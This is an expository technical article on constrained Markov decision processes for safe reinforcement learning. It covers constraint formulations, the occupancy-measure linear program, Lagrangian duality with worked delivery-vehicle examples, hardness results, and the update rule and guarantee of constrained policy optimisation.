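# Constrained Markov decision processes and safe exploration: cost limits fixed in training, and re-optimisation when the rules change

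## What a constrained Markov decision process is

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that acts repeatedly, collects a reward for doing its task, and must keep the expected total of one or more separate costs under stated limits. Operations researchers developed the model for problems such as controlling queues. In machine learning, it is now the usual way to state a safety requirement for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Most CMDP algorithms produce a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that fits one cost and one limit. How well that policy works after the limit or the cost changes depends on where each appears in the mathematical formulation.

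### A robot and its decision process

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) has rewards but no costs. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates it with a battery-powered robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The model tracks only the battery's charge, so its two states are high and low. In each state the agent, the part of the robot's software that makes decisions, chooses an action. It can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one or, when the charge is low, return to base and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

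The outcome of an action is partly random. If the robot starts a search with a high charge, the charge may stay high or drop to low, and the model assigns a fixed probability to each outcome. These transition probabilities have the Markov property, which means they depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot reached that state. Whoever designs the states must therefore include everything about the past that affects the future.

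A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state, π(a|s). For example, the robot could always search when its charge is high and, when its charge is low, recharge with probability 0.9 and search with probability 0.1. A robot with cameras and joints has far too many states to list these probabilities in a table, so a neural network usually computes them instead.

To compare policies one needs a single number for each. The usual choice is the expected discounted return,

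J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and E stands for the average over everything that chance decides. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less: at γ = 0.9, a can that the robot picks up ten steps from now adds about 0.35. Many tasks also break up into episodes, such as working days or trips through a maze, and then a plain sum over the episode will do. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest J(π). Reinforcement learning attempts this without knowing the transition probabilities, by acting and observing what follows.

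### Adding costs and limits

Suppose now that the robot sometimes drives into people's feet. Each collision has a cost of 1, counted separately from the reward for cans. One search in twenty ends in a collision, waiting causes none, and a working day has 200 steps. Ignoring the battery, a robot that searches at every step causes an average of ten collisions a day. If the office sets a limit of four a day on average, the robot can search for at most 80 steps and must wait for the other 120.

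A CMDP adds two things to the MDP to express this. The cost function c(s, a) assigns a cost to each action in each state, and the cost limit d caps the expected total. That total, J_C(π), has the same formula as J(π) with c in place of r. The problem, as Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, and most later researchers pose it, is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

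When there are several cost functions, each has its own limit, and the policy must meet all of them. A policy that does is called feasible, and the amount by which an infeasible policy exceeds a limit is called its constraint violation. Differences in cost below the limit don't affect how policies are ranked. If two robots collect the same number of cans and both stay within the collision limit, one with two collisions a day ranks no higher than one with four.

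A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for every collision. Ray, Achiam and Amodei object in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the Safety Gym suite of simulated robot tasks, that nobody can tell in advance which penalty will give a desired level of safety. For the can-collecting robot, no penalty makes the policy with 80 searches the only optimal one. Suppose a search brings in half a can more than a wait. With a penalty of 9 per collision, searching is still better than waiting at every step, so the ten collisions remain. With a penalty of 11, the robot waits all day. Ray and colleagues add that a fixed penalty ignores what happens during training, even if it eventually leads to a safe policy.

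Ray and colleagues also respond to a criticism from researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their users intend. The criticism is that a cost function can be wrong just as a reward function can, so constraints may only move the difficulty from one function to the other. Ray and colleagues answer that cost functions can also be learned from human data. They conjecture that cost functions will transfer between tasks better than rewards do, since "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. The conjecture is plausible, but even if the cost function transfers, a robot with a new task still needs a new policy, trained with the old cost function and the new reward.

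### The parts of a safety rule

In this formalism, a safety rule has four parts that people don't distinguish in everyday language: a cost function, a limit, a place in a set of constraints, and a mathematical form. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested simulated running robots that incur a cost of 1 on every step at which their speed exceeds a threshold. The limit on the total cost is 25 over an episode of at most 1,000 steps. An engineer might well describe either lowering the speed threshold or lowering the limit from 25 to 10 as a stricter speed rule, but the first changes the cost function and the second changes the limit.

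The choice of constraints matters because separate limits prevent a policy from trading one harm for another. Safety Gym has five kinds of object that a robot may have to avoid, including fragile vases and marked danger areas, and it provides a separate cost signal for each kind the user chooses to constrain. In their own experiments, Ray and colleagues combined all of these into one cost with one limit. A policy can then knock over more vases as long as it enters fewer danger areas, which two separate limits would rule out.

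How strict a limit d is depends on how the costs are added up. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100, whereas 1,000 such steps without discounting add up to 1,000. A limit of 25 is therefore a quarter of the worst case in the discounted setting and a fortieth in the undiscounted one. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) leave discounting out of one of their safety constraints, arguing that in engineering a future threat often matters as much as a present one.

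People have to choose the limit d, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. Ray and colleagues call it "a human-selected hyperparameter", meaning a setting that people fix before training. The Safety Gym environments output a cost at each step but no limit, because their developers regard that choice as the human designer's. Designers may not have a figure ready. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) observe that operators and product managers of real systems often take safety constraints for granted and never specify them. The agent also doesn't observe the limit. Its policy π(a|s) takes only the state as input, and d restricts which policies the training algorithm may select.

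### Forms of constraint

An expected total is an average over episodes, so a policy can meet a limit on it even when some episodes far exceed that limit. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, so it is feasible under a limit of 25, although one episode in ten incurs a cost of four times the limit. A policy with 25 such episodes in every 100 would also be feasible, because its mean cost would be exactly 25.

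A policy that satisfies one form of constraint may violate another. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui) describes seven common formulations, some of which differ only in whether the threshold varies over time. The table applies the main forms to the example, where C is the total cost of one episode.

| Form | Condition | The example policy, with d = 25 |
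|---|---|---|
| Expected total | E[C] ≤ d | Complies: the mean is 10 |
| Chance constraint | P(C ≥ d) ≤ δ | Complies at δ = 0.1, fails at δ = 0.05 |
| Conditional value at risk | Average of C over the worst share α of episodes ≤ d | Fails at α = 0.1, where the average is 100 |
| Almost surely, on the total | P(C ≤ d) = 1 | Fails: one episode in ten exceeds d |
| Every step | P(c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ) = 1 at each step t | Fails if the per-step threshold ξ is 0 |

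A chance constraint limits how often the total reaches a given level but ignores how far beyond it the total goes. If the ten bad episodes cost 10,000 each, the policy would still comply at δ = 0.1. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for the size of the total by averaging over the worst share of episodes. Chow and colleagues define it through the value at risk, the smallest number that the total stays at or below with a given probability. For the example policy, the value at risk at probability 0.9 is 0, since nine episodes in ten cost nothing, while the CVaR of the remaining tenth is 100. (For the worst tenth, Tetteh and Fleming write α = 0.1, whereas Chow and colleagues' formula uses α = 0.9.) The rule has to specify the share as well as d. Over the worst 40 per cent of episodes, the example policy's average falls to exactly 25, and the policy complies.

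Some variants of the chance constraint limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Wachi and colleagues note that this probability is hard to optimise directly, so researchers often use the expected number of unsafe steps instead, which is never smaller than the probability. This substitution is conservative when the limit is a small fraction, but a limit of 25 gives no useful bound on the probability, which cannot exceed 1 anyway.

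The almost-sure form requires each episode's total cost to stay within the limit with probability one. *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* reformulates this version as an ordinary MDP. Constraints on every step suit harms that safe behaviour at other steps cannot offset. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) cites torque limits on robot arms, where exceeding the limit once can permanently damage the hardware, and the minimum distance that a self-driving car must keep. A weaker version requires only that the expected cost at each step stay below a threshold. The threshold may vary from step to step, as when the speed limit changes along a road, and the sequence of thresholds is then part of the problem's definition.

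Tetteh and Fleming measured how far the average cost and the tail diverge in trained policies. They ran policies from five standard algorithms, all of which constrain the expected total cost, for 100 episodes each on simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. On the one task that all five algorithms shared, the policies from Achiam and colleagues' algorithm had a mean cost of 19, within the limit, but a mean of 139 over the worst tenth of episodes. Both figures are averages over three training runs, so an individual run may have had a mean above 25. These policies also had a low return of 2.9, compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms, whose mean costs of 47 to 52 exceeded the limit. No algorithm kept the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes under 25 on any of the three tasks.

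### A safe policy and safe exploration

The condition J_C(π) ≤ d applies to the policy that solves the problem, but a learning agent has to try many other policies before it reaches that one. Achiam and colleagues describe an industrial robot arm that is learning to assemble a new product and may damage itself or the plant, or injure nearby workers, before it finds a good policy. Safe exploration means keeping harm low during learning as well. If πₖ is the policy after the k-th update, one strict version requires J_C(πₖ) ≤ d for every k.

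Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point to algorithms that violate the constraints during training but still produce a trained policy that respects them. Such violations are harmless in a simulator but may be unacceptable on a factory floor. Wachi and colleagues therefore record whether each algorithm they survey has a proof of safety during training or only after convergence, and many have a proof only for after convergence. Ray and colleagues say that the CMDP framework does not by itself provide a way to achieve safe exploration, or even to measure it.

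Ray and colleagues propose measuring the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of steps. Multiplying it by the average episode length gives the average cost of a training episode, which can be compared with d. This is also an average, so an agent that incurs a cost of 200 per episode for the first tenth of its training and 5 per episode after that averages 24.5, just inside a limit of 25. Ray and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that a run with wild swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one, and they report the cost of the final policy alongside the rate.

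### Origins

The mathematics is much older than its use in machine learning. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, dates the first solutions of MDPs by linear programming to 1960 and regards a chapter of Cyrus Derman's 1970 book on Markovian decision processes as the start of the study of MDPs with additional constraints. Derman and Veinott (1972) used almost the present name in the title of a two-page article in *Management Science*, *Constrained Markov decision chains*. The standard reference is Altman (1999), *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which gives a unified treatment of problems where a single controller has several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and minimises one cost subject to upper limits on the others.

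Exact methods from this tradition need a known model and a manageable number of states. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues extended CMDPs to deep reinforcement learning. Their algorithm trained neural-network policies with thousands of parameters on simulated robots under cost limits. In 2019, Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for research on safe exploration, and Kushwaha and colleagues now describe the CMDP as the field's prevalent formalism.

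## Solving the problem exactly when the environment is known

If a designer knows every transition probability and the states are few enough to list, a computer can solve a CMDP exactly. The standard method searches over how often the agent takes each action in each state, rather than over policies directly, because total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of those frequencies.

A delivery vehicle with one state and three speeds can illustrate the whole method. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. The limit d on expected total cost is 7.

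| Speed | Reward per step | Cost per step | Total reward if always chosen | Total cost if always chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8 | 5 |
| Fast | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Always driving fast exceeds the cost limit. The best feasible single-speed policy is always driving at medium speed, which earns 8 and leaves 2 units of the limit unused.

### Occupancy measures and the linear program

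The occupancy measure of a policy, ρ(s, a), is the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, where a visit at step t counts as γᵗ:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

Its entries add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for the vehicle. (Many researchers multiply by 1 − γ, so that the entries add up to 1 and form a probability distribution.) Each visit to a state and action brings the same expected reward and cost whenever it happens, so the totals are

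J(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) and J_C(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a),

where the sums run over all states and actions. Both are linear in ρ.

Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure, because an agent can be in a state only if it started there or arrived there from somewhere. The flow constraints express this. For every state s,

Σₐ ρ(s, a) = β(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′),

where β(s) is the probability of starting in s and the last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. The left side counts the visits to s. The right side counts the starts in s and the arrivals, which come one step after the visits that led to them and so carry an extra factor of γ. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains why these equations are enough: every non-negative table that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of some policy.

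The CMDP then becomes a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use an equivalent form of the following:

maximise Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)
subject to Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d, the flow constraints, and ρ(s, a) ≥ 0.

Each further cost limit adds one line. A solver returns the best ρ, and dividing each entry by the total for its state gives the policy:

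π(a|s) = ρ(s, a) / Σₐ′ ρ(s, a′).

If the total for a state is zero, the agent never goes there and any choice of action will do.

For the vehicle, the only flow constraint is that the three entries sum to 10. Putting all 10 units on medium leaves 2 units of the cost limit unused. Moving one unit from medium to fast adds 0.2 to the reward and 0.5 to the cost, so four units can move, leaving 6 on medium and 4 on fast. The total cost is then 0.5 × 6 + 1 × 4 = 7 and the total reward is 0.8 × 6 + 1 × 4 = 8.8. Slow driving cannot improve on this, because moving a unit from medium to slow loses 0.4 of reward. It also frees 0.5 of cost, but that only lets one more unit move from medium to fast, which adds 0.2. The optimal policy therefore drives at medium speed 60 per cent of the time and fast 40 per cent.

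For tasks with a fixed number of steps, *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) uses a separate occupancy measure for each step and links each to the previous one. The program is still linear, but it has more unknowns, and the policy may depend on the step number.

The number of unknowns limits this method to small problems. Tercan and Ozay apply it to a simulated pendulum whose state consists of an angle and an angular velocity. They divide each into 50 bins and allow seven levels of torque, which gives 2,500 states and 17,500 unknowns. A robot described by six such quantities would have more than 15 billion states.

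### Randomisation and the starting distribution

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that chooses one action in each state with certainty, but in a CMDP an optimal policy may have to randomise. In the vehicle example, a fixed speed either exceeds the limit or leaves some of it unused. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, if a problem with M constraints has a feasible policy, it has an optimal stationary policy (one that ignores the step number) that uses at most M more actions than a policy without randomisation. With one limit, the agent needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions.

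The same article proves that some optimal policy stops randomising after a certain step. The vehicle could drive fast for four steps, drive fast with probability 0.855 at the fifth, and stay at medium speed from then on. The discounted occupancy is again 6 for medium and 4 for fast, so the total reward and cost do not change. A designer may prefer such a policy because random decisions are hard to reproduce and defend. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* raises this concern about websites and self-driving cars.

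The optimal policy in a constrained MDP can also depend on the distribution of starting states. In an ordinary MDP, one policy is optimal for every starting distribution, because the best action in a state depends only on what can happen afterwards. A limit on expected cost applies to the average over all starting states, so a policy can exceed the limit from some of them if its costs from others are low enough.

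*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* has an example with two states, left and right, and a discount factor of 0, so only the first step counts. In the left state the agent can stay, for no reward and no cost, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. In the right state it can only stay, for a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The limit on the expected cost is 0. If the agent starts on the left at most half of the time, the negative costs from starting on the right offset the cost of always moving right. If it starts on the left 60 per cent of the time, it must stay there with probability 1/3. At 80 per cent that probability rises to 3/4, and an agent that always starts on the left can never move.

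Whether a policy is feasible depends on the starting distribution as well as on the cost function and the limit. Tercan and Ozay showed this with a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright at the surface of a body of water, with limits on the time under water and on the torque. They computed optimal policies for three starting distributions and tested each on 100 random ones, counting how often it met both limits and came within 0.01 of the best possible reward. The policy for starts near the top passed in 33 per cent of cases, the one for starts near the bottom in 1 per cent, and the one for uniformly distributed starts in 51 per cent. The first policy exceeded the torque limit under most other distributions. A pendulum that starts near the top needs little torque, so this policy could use a great deal in states that it seldom visited without exceeding the limit. The policy for starts near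 the bottom met the limits under more distributions, but it often used too little torque to come close to the best reward.

### The multiplier and the dual problem

The same problem has a second form, in which a price on cost replaces the limit. The price is the multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, and it appears in the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d).

For a fixed λ ≥ 0, the term λd is constant, so maximising L over policies means solving an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. Call the maximum g(λ). Any feasible policy has J_C(π) ≤ d, so its L is at least as large as its reward, and g(λ) is therefore at least as large as the best feasible reward. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimises this upper bound.

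For the vehicle, g(λ) is the largest of three numbers: 4 + 7λ for slow, 8 + 2λ for medium and 10 − 3λ for fast. When λ is 0, fast driving is best and the bound is 10. As λ increases, the bound falls until λ reaches 0.4, where medium and fast tie at 8.8, and then rises. The lowest bound, 8.8, equals the reward that the linear program found.

Linear programming gives the dual problem directly. It has one unknown W(s) for each state, which at the solution is the best penalised total reward from the states that matter to the optimum, and one multiplier for each limit:

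minimise Σ β(s) W(s) + λd
subject to W(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λ c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′) for all s and a, and λ ≥ 0.

The vehicle has W = 6 and λ = 0.4, and 6 + 0.4 × 7 is again 8.8.

The starting distribution β and the limit d appear only in the objective to be minimised, so if either changes, the old W and λ still satisfy the constraints. Inserting them into the new objective gives an upper bound on the new optimal reward without solving the problem again. Tercan and Ozay tested this bound for changed starting distributions on 100 random CMDPs with 100 states each. Even for the distributions furthest from the original, the bound was typically 0.3 per cent above the true optimum. However, the bound does not provide a new policy, and the old policy may be infeasible under the new conditions.

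### Why the two problems have the same answer

The two answers for the vehicle are equal because of the shape of the graph of V(d), the best total reward under limit d. At d = 0 the vehicle can only drive slowly, and V is 4. As the limit rises to 5, medium driving replaces slow driving and V rises in a straight line to 8, gaining 0.8 per unit of limit. The graph has a kink at d = 5, because from there to d = 10 fast driving replaces medium driving and V gains only 0.4 per unit. V is 8.8 at d = 7 and 10 at d = 10. Beyond that the graph is flat, because the vehicle already drives fast all the time.

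The slope of the graph is the multiplier, the extra reward per unit increase in the limit. It is 0.4 at a limit of 7 and 0 above 10, where the limit no longer restricts the policy. At the kink, any multiplier from 0.4 to 0.8 solves the dual problem.

The slope never increases from left to right, so V is concave. This holds for every CMDP with limits on expected totals, because agents can mix policies. For example, the best policies for limits of 5 and 10 earn 8 and 10. An agent that tosses a coin at the start to choose between them has an expected cost of 7.5 and an expected reward of 9. Its occupancy measure is the average of the two policies' measures. This average satisfies the flow constraints because they are linear, so a single stationary policy has the same occupancy measure, and V(7.5) is at least 9. The same argument works for any two limits and any mixing proportion, because the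 set of occupancy measures is convex.

The two problems have the same optimal value because V is concave. Of all the straight lines of slope λ that never fall below the graph of V, the lowest has height g(λ) at the limit d. At any point inside its range, a concave graph has a line that touches it there and never falls below it. The height of that line at d is V(d), so the lowest upper bound equals the best reward. For the vehicle at a limit of 7, the line is 6 + 0.4d.

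The argument fails without mixing. If the vehicle had to choose one speed and keep it forever, V would be a step function: 4 for limits below 5, then 8 for limits below 10, then 10. The lowest line of slope 0.4 would not change, so the dual problem would still give 8.8 at a limit of 7, while the best reward would be 8. The difference of 0.8 is called a duality gap.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that discounted CMDPs with continuous states and actions have no duality gap if the reward and cost functions are bounded and at least one policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit. The second requirement is Slater's condition, which the vehicle satisfies for any limit above 0 because slow driving has zero cost. Their proof relies on the concavity of V, which they call the perturbation function. With finitely many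 states and actions, ordinary linear programming theory gives the same result whenever a feasible policy exists.

The theorem is not obvious, because the total reward is usually not a concave function of the policy's probabilities. For example, if a task gives a reward only when the agent chooses the right action twice in a row, and it does so with probability p each time, the expected reward is proportional to p², which is not concave. Optimising over occupancy measures instead of policies removes this difficulty.

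The theorem also assumes that the transition probabilities are fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small counterexample in which a policy must allow for a range of transition probabilities. The duality gap in this example is positive, and it returns to zero when the range shrinks to a single value.

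Even a zero gap guarantees only that the two problems have the same optimal value. As with the can-collecting robot's collision penalty, the correct value of λ may not be enough to identify the right policy. At λ = 0.4, medium driving, fast driving and every mixture of the two maximise the Lagrangian, so an ordinary MDP solver could return the policy that always drives fast, which has a total cost of 10.

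*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which this ambiguity is harder to avoid. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in a place between them. Choosing with equal probability between the two moves available in each place solves the task, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards singles out this policy. With equal weights every policy scores the same, and any other weighting favours some other policy. The linear program avoids this problem because it returns the occupancy measure, but methods that learn the multiplier by gradient steps have to deal with it.

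### What a neural-network policy loses

A neural network cannot represent every possible policy, and two policies that it can represent may have no mixture that it can. The argument for concavity then no longer holds exactly. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Suppose that for every policy there is a setting of the network whose action probabilities, in each state, differ from that policy's by at most ε in total. The optimal value of the network's dual problem then lies below the true optimum by at most

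(B₀ + ‖λ‖₁ B) ε / (1 − γ).

Here B₀ is the largest possible reward per step, B is the largest possible cost per step, and ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the problem. The vehicle has B₀ = B = 1 and λ = 0.4, so a network with ε = 0.01 would lose at most 0.14 out of 8.8.

Common networks may not satisfy the assumption. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that a network often outputs only the mean of a probability distribution, and sometimes its variance. If the vehicle could choose any speed, a network that outputs a bell curve could not represent a policy that chooses between two separate speeds and never picks one in between.

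Training is another source of error. The bound describes the best network weights, but finding them requires maximising the Lagrangian over the weights, which is not a concave problem. Paternain and colleagues assume in their convergence result that the learning algorithm always comes within a fixed distance δ of the maximum, and δ appears in the final error.

Paternain and colleagues illustrate both kinds of loss with an agent that must cross one of two bridges to reach a goal on a grid. The shorter route crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99 per cent probability. The duality gap effectively vanished when an exact shortest-path algorithm maximised the Lagrangian in every round, but it shrank more slowly with a single step of gradient-based learning per round. They then forced the policy to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike. The gap grew with the size of the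 groups, and with the largest groups the agent could not learn a successful policy.

### Which constraints are hard to compute with

For expected totals and randomised policies, the linear program can be solved in time that grows polynomially with the number of states and actions. Two seemingly minor changes remove this guarantee.

If randomisation is forbidden, deciding whether any feasible policy exists is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains this through a classic puzzle, whether a route through a network can visit each of N points once and return to its start. The points become states, the links become actions, and each departure from the starting point earns a reward of 1. A deterministic policy that returns every N steps has a total discounted reward of exactly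 1/(1 − γᴺ). An upper and a lower bound can together require that total, and a deterministic policy that meets both solves the puzzle. Approximation is easier, at least with a single constraint, for which McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives a polynomial-time algorithm that computes near-optimal deterministic policies.

The other change is to require that the running total of cost stay within the budget at every step, whatever happens by chance. McMahan and Zhu (2024) call this an anytime constraint in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. This is different from limiting the cost of each step separately. Their example is a car that must not run out of fuel on the way. Driving uses up the budget, and refuelling counts as a negative cost. If costs are never negative, an anytime constraint is the same as an almost-sure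 limit on the final total.

McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-hard even with one state and two actions. Suppose that at each step the agent can take or leave an item with a value and a weight. If the value is the reward, the weight is the cost and the capacity of a bag is the budget, an optimal policy is an optimal way to pack the bag. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. With two or more constraints, finding any feasible policy is NP-hard, and so is finding a feasible policy whose reward is within a chosen distance of the optimum.

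Linear programming fails here because a small change in the budget can make the best reward jump. If the only item has weight 5 and value 8, cutting the budget from 5 to 4.99 drops the best reward from 8 to 0. Randomising does not smooth out the jump, because every possible outcome has to stay within the budget. McMahan and Zhu show that some deterministic policy is always optimal, but it has to keep track of the cost so far. The number of possible running totals can double with every step, and their exact method took about a minute on a problem with only 15 steps.

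Allowing a small overrun makes the problem much easier. If the costs are not too large and the number of constraints is fixed, McMahan and Zhu can round the running totals and compute in polynomial time a policy that earns at least the optimal reward and exceeds the budget by at most a chosen amount ε. With an allowed overrun of 10 per cent, their program solved problems with 100 steps in about two seconds. A designer who cannot accept any overrun can run the same algorithm with a budget of B − ε instead of B. The policy then stays within B, but because of the jumps it may earn far less than the best policy for B.

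*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) extends this approach to expected totals, chance constraints, almost-sure limits, their anytime versions and combinations of these. Its algorithm was the first polynomial-time approximation for chance constraints, which researchers had introduced to the field more than a decade earlier. The algorithm makes a budget part of the state. With each action, the agent also chooses a budget for every possible next state, and the present cost combined with those future budgets must fit within the current one. The algorithm combines the future budgets by taking their probability-weighted average for an expected total and their maximum for an almost-sure limit. Rounding the budgets keeps their number manageable and causes the overrun of at most ε.

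The result holds only if the costs are polynomially bounded and the number of constraints is fixed, and McMahan shows that neither condition can be dropped unless P = NP. Even polynomial running time can be long. With one constraint, the running-time bound grows with the sixth power of the number of states, so doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by 64. In tests on knapsack problems, a version that used function approximation was faster than this algorithm but worse at keeping to the budget. McMahan nevertheless expects function approximation to be the only practical option for very large state spaces.

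## Constrained policy optimisation

The linear program requires a list of states and their transition probabilities, which nobody has for a walking robot. Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) for such problems. It improves a neural-network policy through many small updates. Before each update, the current policy acts for a batch of 50,000 or 100,000 steps, which the algorithm uses to estimate how small changes in the network's weights would affect reward and cost. It then makes the change with the largest predicted gain in reward that keeps the predicted cost within d. CPO aims to keep every policy within the limit throughout training, as well as the final one.

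### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

At each update, CPO chooses among policies that have not yet been run, so it has to predict their costs. It does this with the cost advantage, A_C(s, a), which is the extra total cost if the agent takes action a once in state s and then returns to its current policy, compared with following that policy throughout. The estimates come from critics, which are neural networks trained to predict the future reward or cost from a state.

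For any two policies π and π′,

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ).

Here A_C is the cost advantage function of π, the actions come from π′, and the states are weighted by their discounted frequency under π′. The delivery vehicle from the previous section has a total cost of 5 if it always drives at medium speed. One fast step followed by medium driving costs 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the cost advantage of driving fast is 0.5. Dividing by 1 − γ = 0.1 gives 5, the difference in total cost between always driving fast and always driving at medium speed.

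The vehicle has only one state. In larger problems a new policy also changes which states the agent reaches, and the batch contains only states that the old policy reached. CPO uses the old states anyway, which turns the exact formula into an approximation, the surrogate cost. Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on the error:

J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) + E_old[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) + 2γεD / (1 − γ)².

E_old is the average over the old policy's states and the new policy's actions. D measures how much the two policies differ. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities in each state, averaged over the old policy's states. ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. If the policies are identical, ε and D are both zero and the bound is exact. A matching lower bound holds for the reward.

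### One update, step by step

The two bounds suggest a safe update: maximise the lower bound on the reward while keeping the upper bound on the cost within d. If the first policy is feasible, every later one is feasible too, and the reward never falls. With γ close to 1, however, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² makes the error terms so large that the policy would hardly move. CPO therefore drops the error terms and limits the size of the update instead:

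maximise E_old[A(s, a)]
subject to J_C(πₖ) + E_old[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d
and average KL(π‖πₖ) ≤ δ.

A is the reward advantage, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The policies within δ of the current one form the trust region. Without the cost condition, the update is the same as in trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an earlier algorithm for ordinary MDPs.

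Even this problem is too hard to solve directly for a network with thousands of weights. For a small change x in the weights, CPO approximates the reward and the cost by straight lines and the divergence by a quadratic function:

maximise gᵀx
subject to (J_C(πₖ) − d) + bᵀx ≤ 0
and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The gradients g and b give the predicted change in reward and cost per unit change in each weight, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence. The limit d appears only in the difference J_C(πₖ) − d, the amount by which the current policy's cost exceeds the limit.

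Suppose a network has two weights, with g = (10, 10), b = (20, 0), δ = 0.01 and d = 25, and H is the identity matrix. Raising either weight improves the reward equally, but only the first affects the cost. The trust region is a circle of radius √0.02, about 0.141.

| Cost of current policy | Step x | Predicted change in reward | Predicted cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | (0.1, 0.1) | +2 | 22 |
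| 24 | (0.05, 0.132) | +1.82 | 25 |
| 27 | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 25 |
| 29 | (−0.141, 0) | −1.41 | 26.2 |

When the current policy's cost is 20, the limit of 25 makes no difference, and CPO takes the same step as TRPO. At 24, CPO moves the first weight less than TRPO would and the second weight more. At 27, the policy is infeasible, but some steps within the trust region bring the predicted cost back to 25, and CPO takes the best of them. At 29, meeting the limit would require lowering the first weight by 0.2, which is outside the trust region.

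CPO finds the steps in the first three rows by solving a small dual problem with one multiplier, λ, for the cost limit and another, η, for the trust region. The solution is x = H⁻¹(g − λb)/η. In the example, λ is 0 at a cost of 20, about 0.31 at 24 and 1 at 27. With a single limit, a formula gives both multipliers, and each further limit adds only one unknown, however many weights the network has. Handling H takes the most computation. The humanoid robot in the original experiments had a policy with about 9,000 weights, so its H has about 81 million entries. CPO avoids inverting H by using the conjugate gradient method, which approximates products such as H⁻¹g iteratively.

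Because of these approximations, the proposed step may violate the conditions it was meant to satisfy. A line search therefore checks the surrogate cost and the divergence on the batch and shortens the step until both are acceptable.

When no step in the trust region can reach the limit, as at a cost of 29, CPO uses a recovery step:

x = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) H⁻¹b.

The recovery step goes as far as the trust region allows in the direction that lowers the cost, and ignores the reward. Its formula does not contain the cost limit d, which only determines when the algorithm takes the step. Lowering d far enough below the current cost would trigger it, just as a bad update does. CPO therefore uses d in the cost condition, the test for recovery and the line search.

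### What the guarantee promises

Achiam and colleagues describe CPO as having guarantees for "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". The precise statement follows from the error bound, because D cannot exceed √(δ/2) inside the trust region:

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

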